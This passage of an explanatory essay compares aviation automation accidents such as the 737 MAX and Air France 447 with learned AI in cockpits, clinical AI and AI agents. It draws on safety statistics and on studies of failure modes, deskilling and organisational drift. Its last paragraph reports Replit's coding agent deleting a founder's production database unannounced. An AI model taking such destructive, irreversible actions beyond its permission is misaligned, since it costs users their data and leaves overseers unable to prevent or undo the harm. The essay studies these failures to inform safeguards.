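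The kind of automation matters too. Airbus reports that accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground fell by 87% from the second generation to the third, and credits navigation displays and terrain warnings. Loss-of-control accidents fell by 91% from the third to the fourth, which Airbus attributes to automatic flight limits. Airbus's *Accident Rates* bases a similar figure on 257 million fourth-generation flights. These gains came largely from automation that informs the pilot or limits the aircraft, and such automation can also be built around a learned component.

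Flying has continued to get safer. According to the aviation magazine Airways, IATA's five-year average fell from one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. A learned component therefore has to match a very good record. To show with 95% confidence that aircraft with the component have a lower rate than the fourth generation's 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, airlines would need about 75 million flights without a fatal accident, more than three years of all fourth-generation flying.

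### Failures with no counterpart in the accidents

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives engineers six questions to ask about an AI component's output. Most of these questions have a parallel in the accidents.

| Question | Closest event in the accidents | What a learned component adds |
|---|---|---|
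| Accuracy: how often is the output acceptable? | None | Some errors even with good data in familiar conditions |
| Bias: do the errors follow a pattern? | The autothrottle never guarded speed in HOLD | Nobody chose the pattern or wrote it down |
| Variability: does the same input give the same output? | MCAS ran on alternate computers, so a bad sensor could trigger it on one flight and not the next | Language models can vary their answers by design, though a frozen camera network does not |
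| Stability: does a small change in input change the output a lot? | The flight director on Air France 447 came and went | Such jumps can occur anywhere among many inputs |
| Uncertainty: does the system report doubt? | The stall warning on Air France 447 fell silent when its data became invalid | Confidence can rise as inputs become stranger |
| Robustness: does it fail gently near the edge of its design conditions? | The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected abruptly | The output may look normal, and nobody knows exactly where the edge is |

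Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary air traffic control assistant and have not shown that it finds risks other methods miss. But their question about accuracy points to the clearest difference between conventional cockpit automation and learned systems. A conventional autopilot does what its specification requires when it has good data and is within its design conditions, whereas a neural network that locates the runway from camera images can get the position wrong even on a clear day with a clean lens.

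The accidents could also lead designers to underestimate errors in the software itself. Nearly all the faults lay in specifications, assumptions and displays. Software errors were rare partly because certification is so strict about tracing each line of code to a requirement, though some still get through, such as the one that disabled the AOA DISAGREE alert on most MAX aircraft. A learned component cannot pass the same kind of check, so its accidents may come more often from the component itself.

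Input checks matter more for learned systems, because nobody wrote down how much a network relies on each sensor. Pilots are also a weaker safeguard, because a plausible wrong number gives them less warning than a turning trim wheel. The need to limit a function's authority is almost unchanged.

Learning from an accident may be harder with a learned system, because investigators cannot find the faulty rule. They can rerun a frozen network on the same data, but only if the aircraft recorded the raw inputs and the exact version of the network.

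### Lessons carried to medicine and AI agents

Endsley's testimony describes the MAX accidents accurately on most points. She notes that the version of MCAS on the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker compared two sensors and engaged only once, so the main remedies already existed. She is right that the Ethiopian crew restored power to the trim only after about two and a half minutes of heavy control forces. Her suggestion that they lost track of their speed because they relied on the autothrottle is more speculative, since only a preliminary report existed at the time. She gives the pilot response time Boeing assumed as three seconds, but the guidance Boeing followed allowed four.

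Her seven design principles include reliable automation, clear alarms and help with diagnosing several alarms at once, and all seven fit the MAX. Another principle, that pilots should always be able to override the automation, fits the other accidents less well. On Asiana 214, the autothrottle went into HOLD because the pilot overrode the thrust levers. On Air France 447, the pilot had full control and put the plane into a climb.

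The radiologists John Mongan and Marc Kohli drew five lessons from the MAX for AI that reads medical images, as HealthExec, a health-industry news site, summarises:

1. A failing system can be worse than having no system.
2. Its inputs need as much care as the algorithm, and it should cross-check them.
3. Users must know that it exists and be trained on how it fails.
4. A system that acts by itself should announce its actions and have a simple, lasting override.
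5. Regulation is necessary but may not be enough.

All five follow from the accidents. The first fits MCAS especially well, because a false activation was far more dangerous than losing the function.

News accounts of the paper describe the accidents less accurately. HealthExec calls MCAS "AI-incorporating", and Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, writes that the aircraft crashed "due to AI failure". MCAS contained no AI. Diagnostic Imaging also reports that the aircraft had no way to disable the system, although the cutout switches did so. These errors may be the reporters' own, since the radiologists they quote mostly talk about automated systems in general. *Explainable AI*, a paper on how AI systems reach decisions, more carefully treats MCAS as an embedded computer system and AI as something that such systems will increasingly use.

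Mongan gives the example of a program that is meant to sort scans by urgency but puts the least urgent first, because its designers and installers disagreed about whether a high number meant "urgent". This could happen with either a learned or a conventional program. The fault is in the connection between two parts, as it was in most of the accidents. The lessons therefore apply well to how a hospital installs AI, but they are little help with a network that misreads an unfamiliar scan.

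Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), whose team includes flight-safety staff from Lufthansa, compare medicine and aviation more broadly in *Flight rules for clinical AI*. They propose regular practice without AI, training in basic skills before trainees use it, and simulations in which the AI fails or becomes unavailable without warning. They cite a study in which endoscopists who were used to AI assistance found precancerous growths less often once it was removed, a drop of 6 percentage points. This is direct evidence that something like pilots' loss of skill also occurs in medicine, though one study cannot show how common it is.

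They report four deaths on Asiana 214, but three people died. They also say that older cockpit automation, unlike generative AI, had explicit failure modes and standard alerts. That is true of their example, automatic landing systems, which have published crosswind limits, but it was not true of MCAS, which had no alert of its own, or of the autothrottle in HOLD. Medicine should not assume that aviation had solved this problem before AI arrived.

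Barkett and colleagues draw lessons from the accidents for companies that develop AI. They look for four mechanisms that make organisations accept growing risk: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structures that keep warnings from decision-makers, and the weakening of independent oversight. All four appear to some degree in the MAX accidents, and false assurance also appears before Air France 447 and Turkish Airlines 1951. None of the four is clear in the evidence on Qantas 72, where engineers missed one case in a design they had tested.

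Barkett and colleagues also call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. That goes too far, because flights without a failure do put an upper limit on the failure rate. The mistake is to claim more than that, or to apply the limit to a system that has since changed. They admit that they cannot yet prove that AI companies are drifting in this way, and propose a test using the companies' published safety policies. If revisions follow new safety findings, the companies are learning, but if revisions follow competitors' moves, the companies are probably drifting.

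More failures have been recorded for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing code or making purchases for a user. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when users took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. What users could know, see, stop and undo depended on the agent's setup as well as the underlying model.

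Those four questions work well on the accidents, which Wang and colleagues did not study. The MAX crews did not know about MCAS and had no display of it. They could stop it, but the switch that stopped it permanently also cut off the electric trim they needed to reverse its effect. The crew of Asiana 214 could see the speed and restore it, but did not know that nothing was controlling it.

Like a list of accidents, the incident collection contains only failures, and it is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed more than 200 in all. The collection can show what kinds of failures occur, but not how often an agent fails.

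Wang and colleagues note that research on mode confusion concerned trained operators of automation with fixed functions, while agents take open-ended requests from ordinary users. Recovery can also differ. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database, and he learned of it only afterwards. A pilot can reverse a wrong trim movement if they notice it in time, but noticing a deletion does not restore the data. Actions like this need a safeguard in place beforehand, such as a separate approval or a backup that the agent cannot reach.
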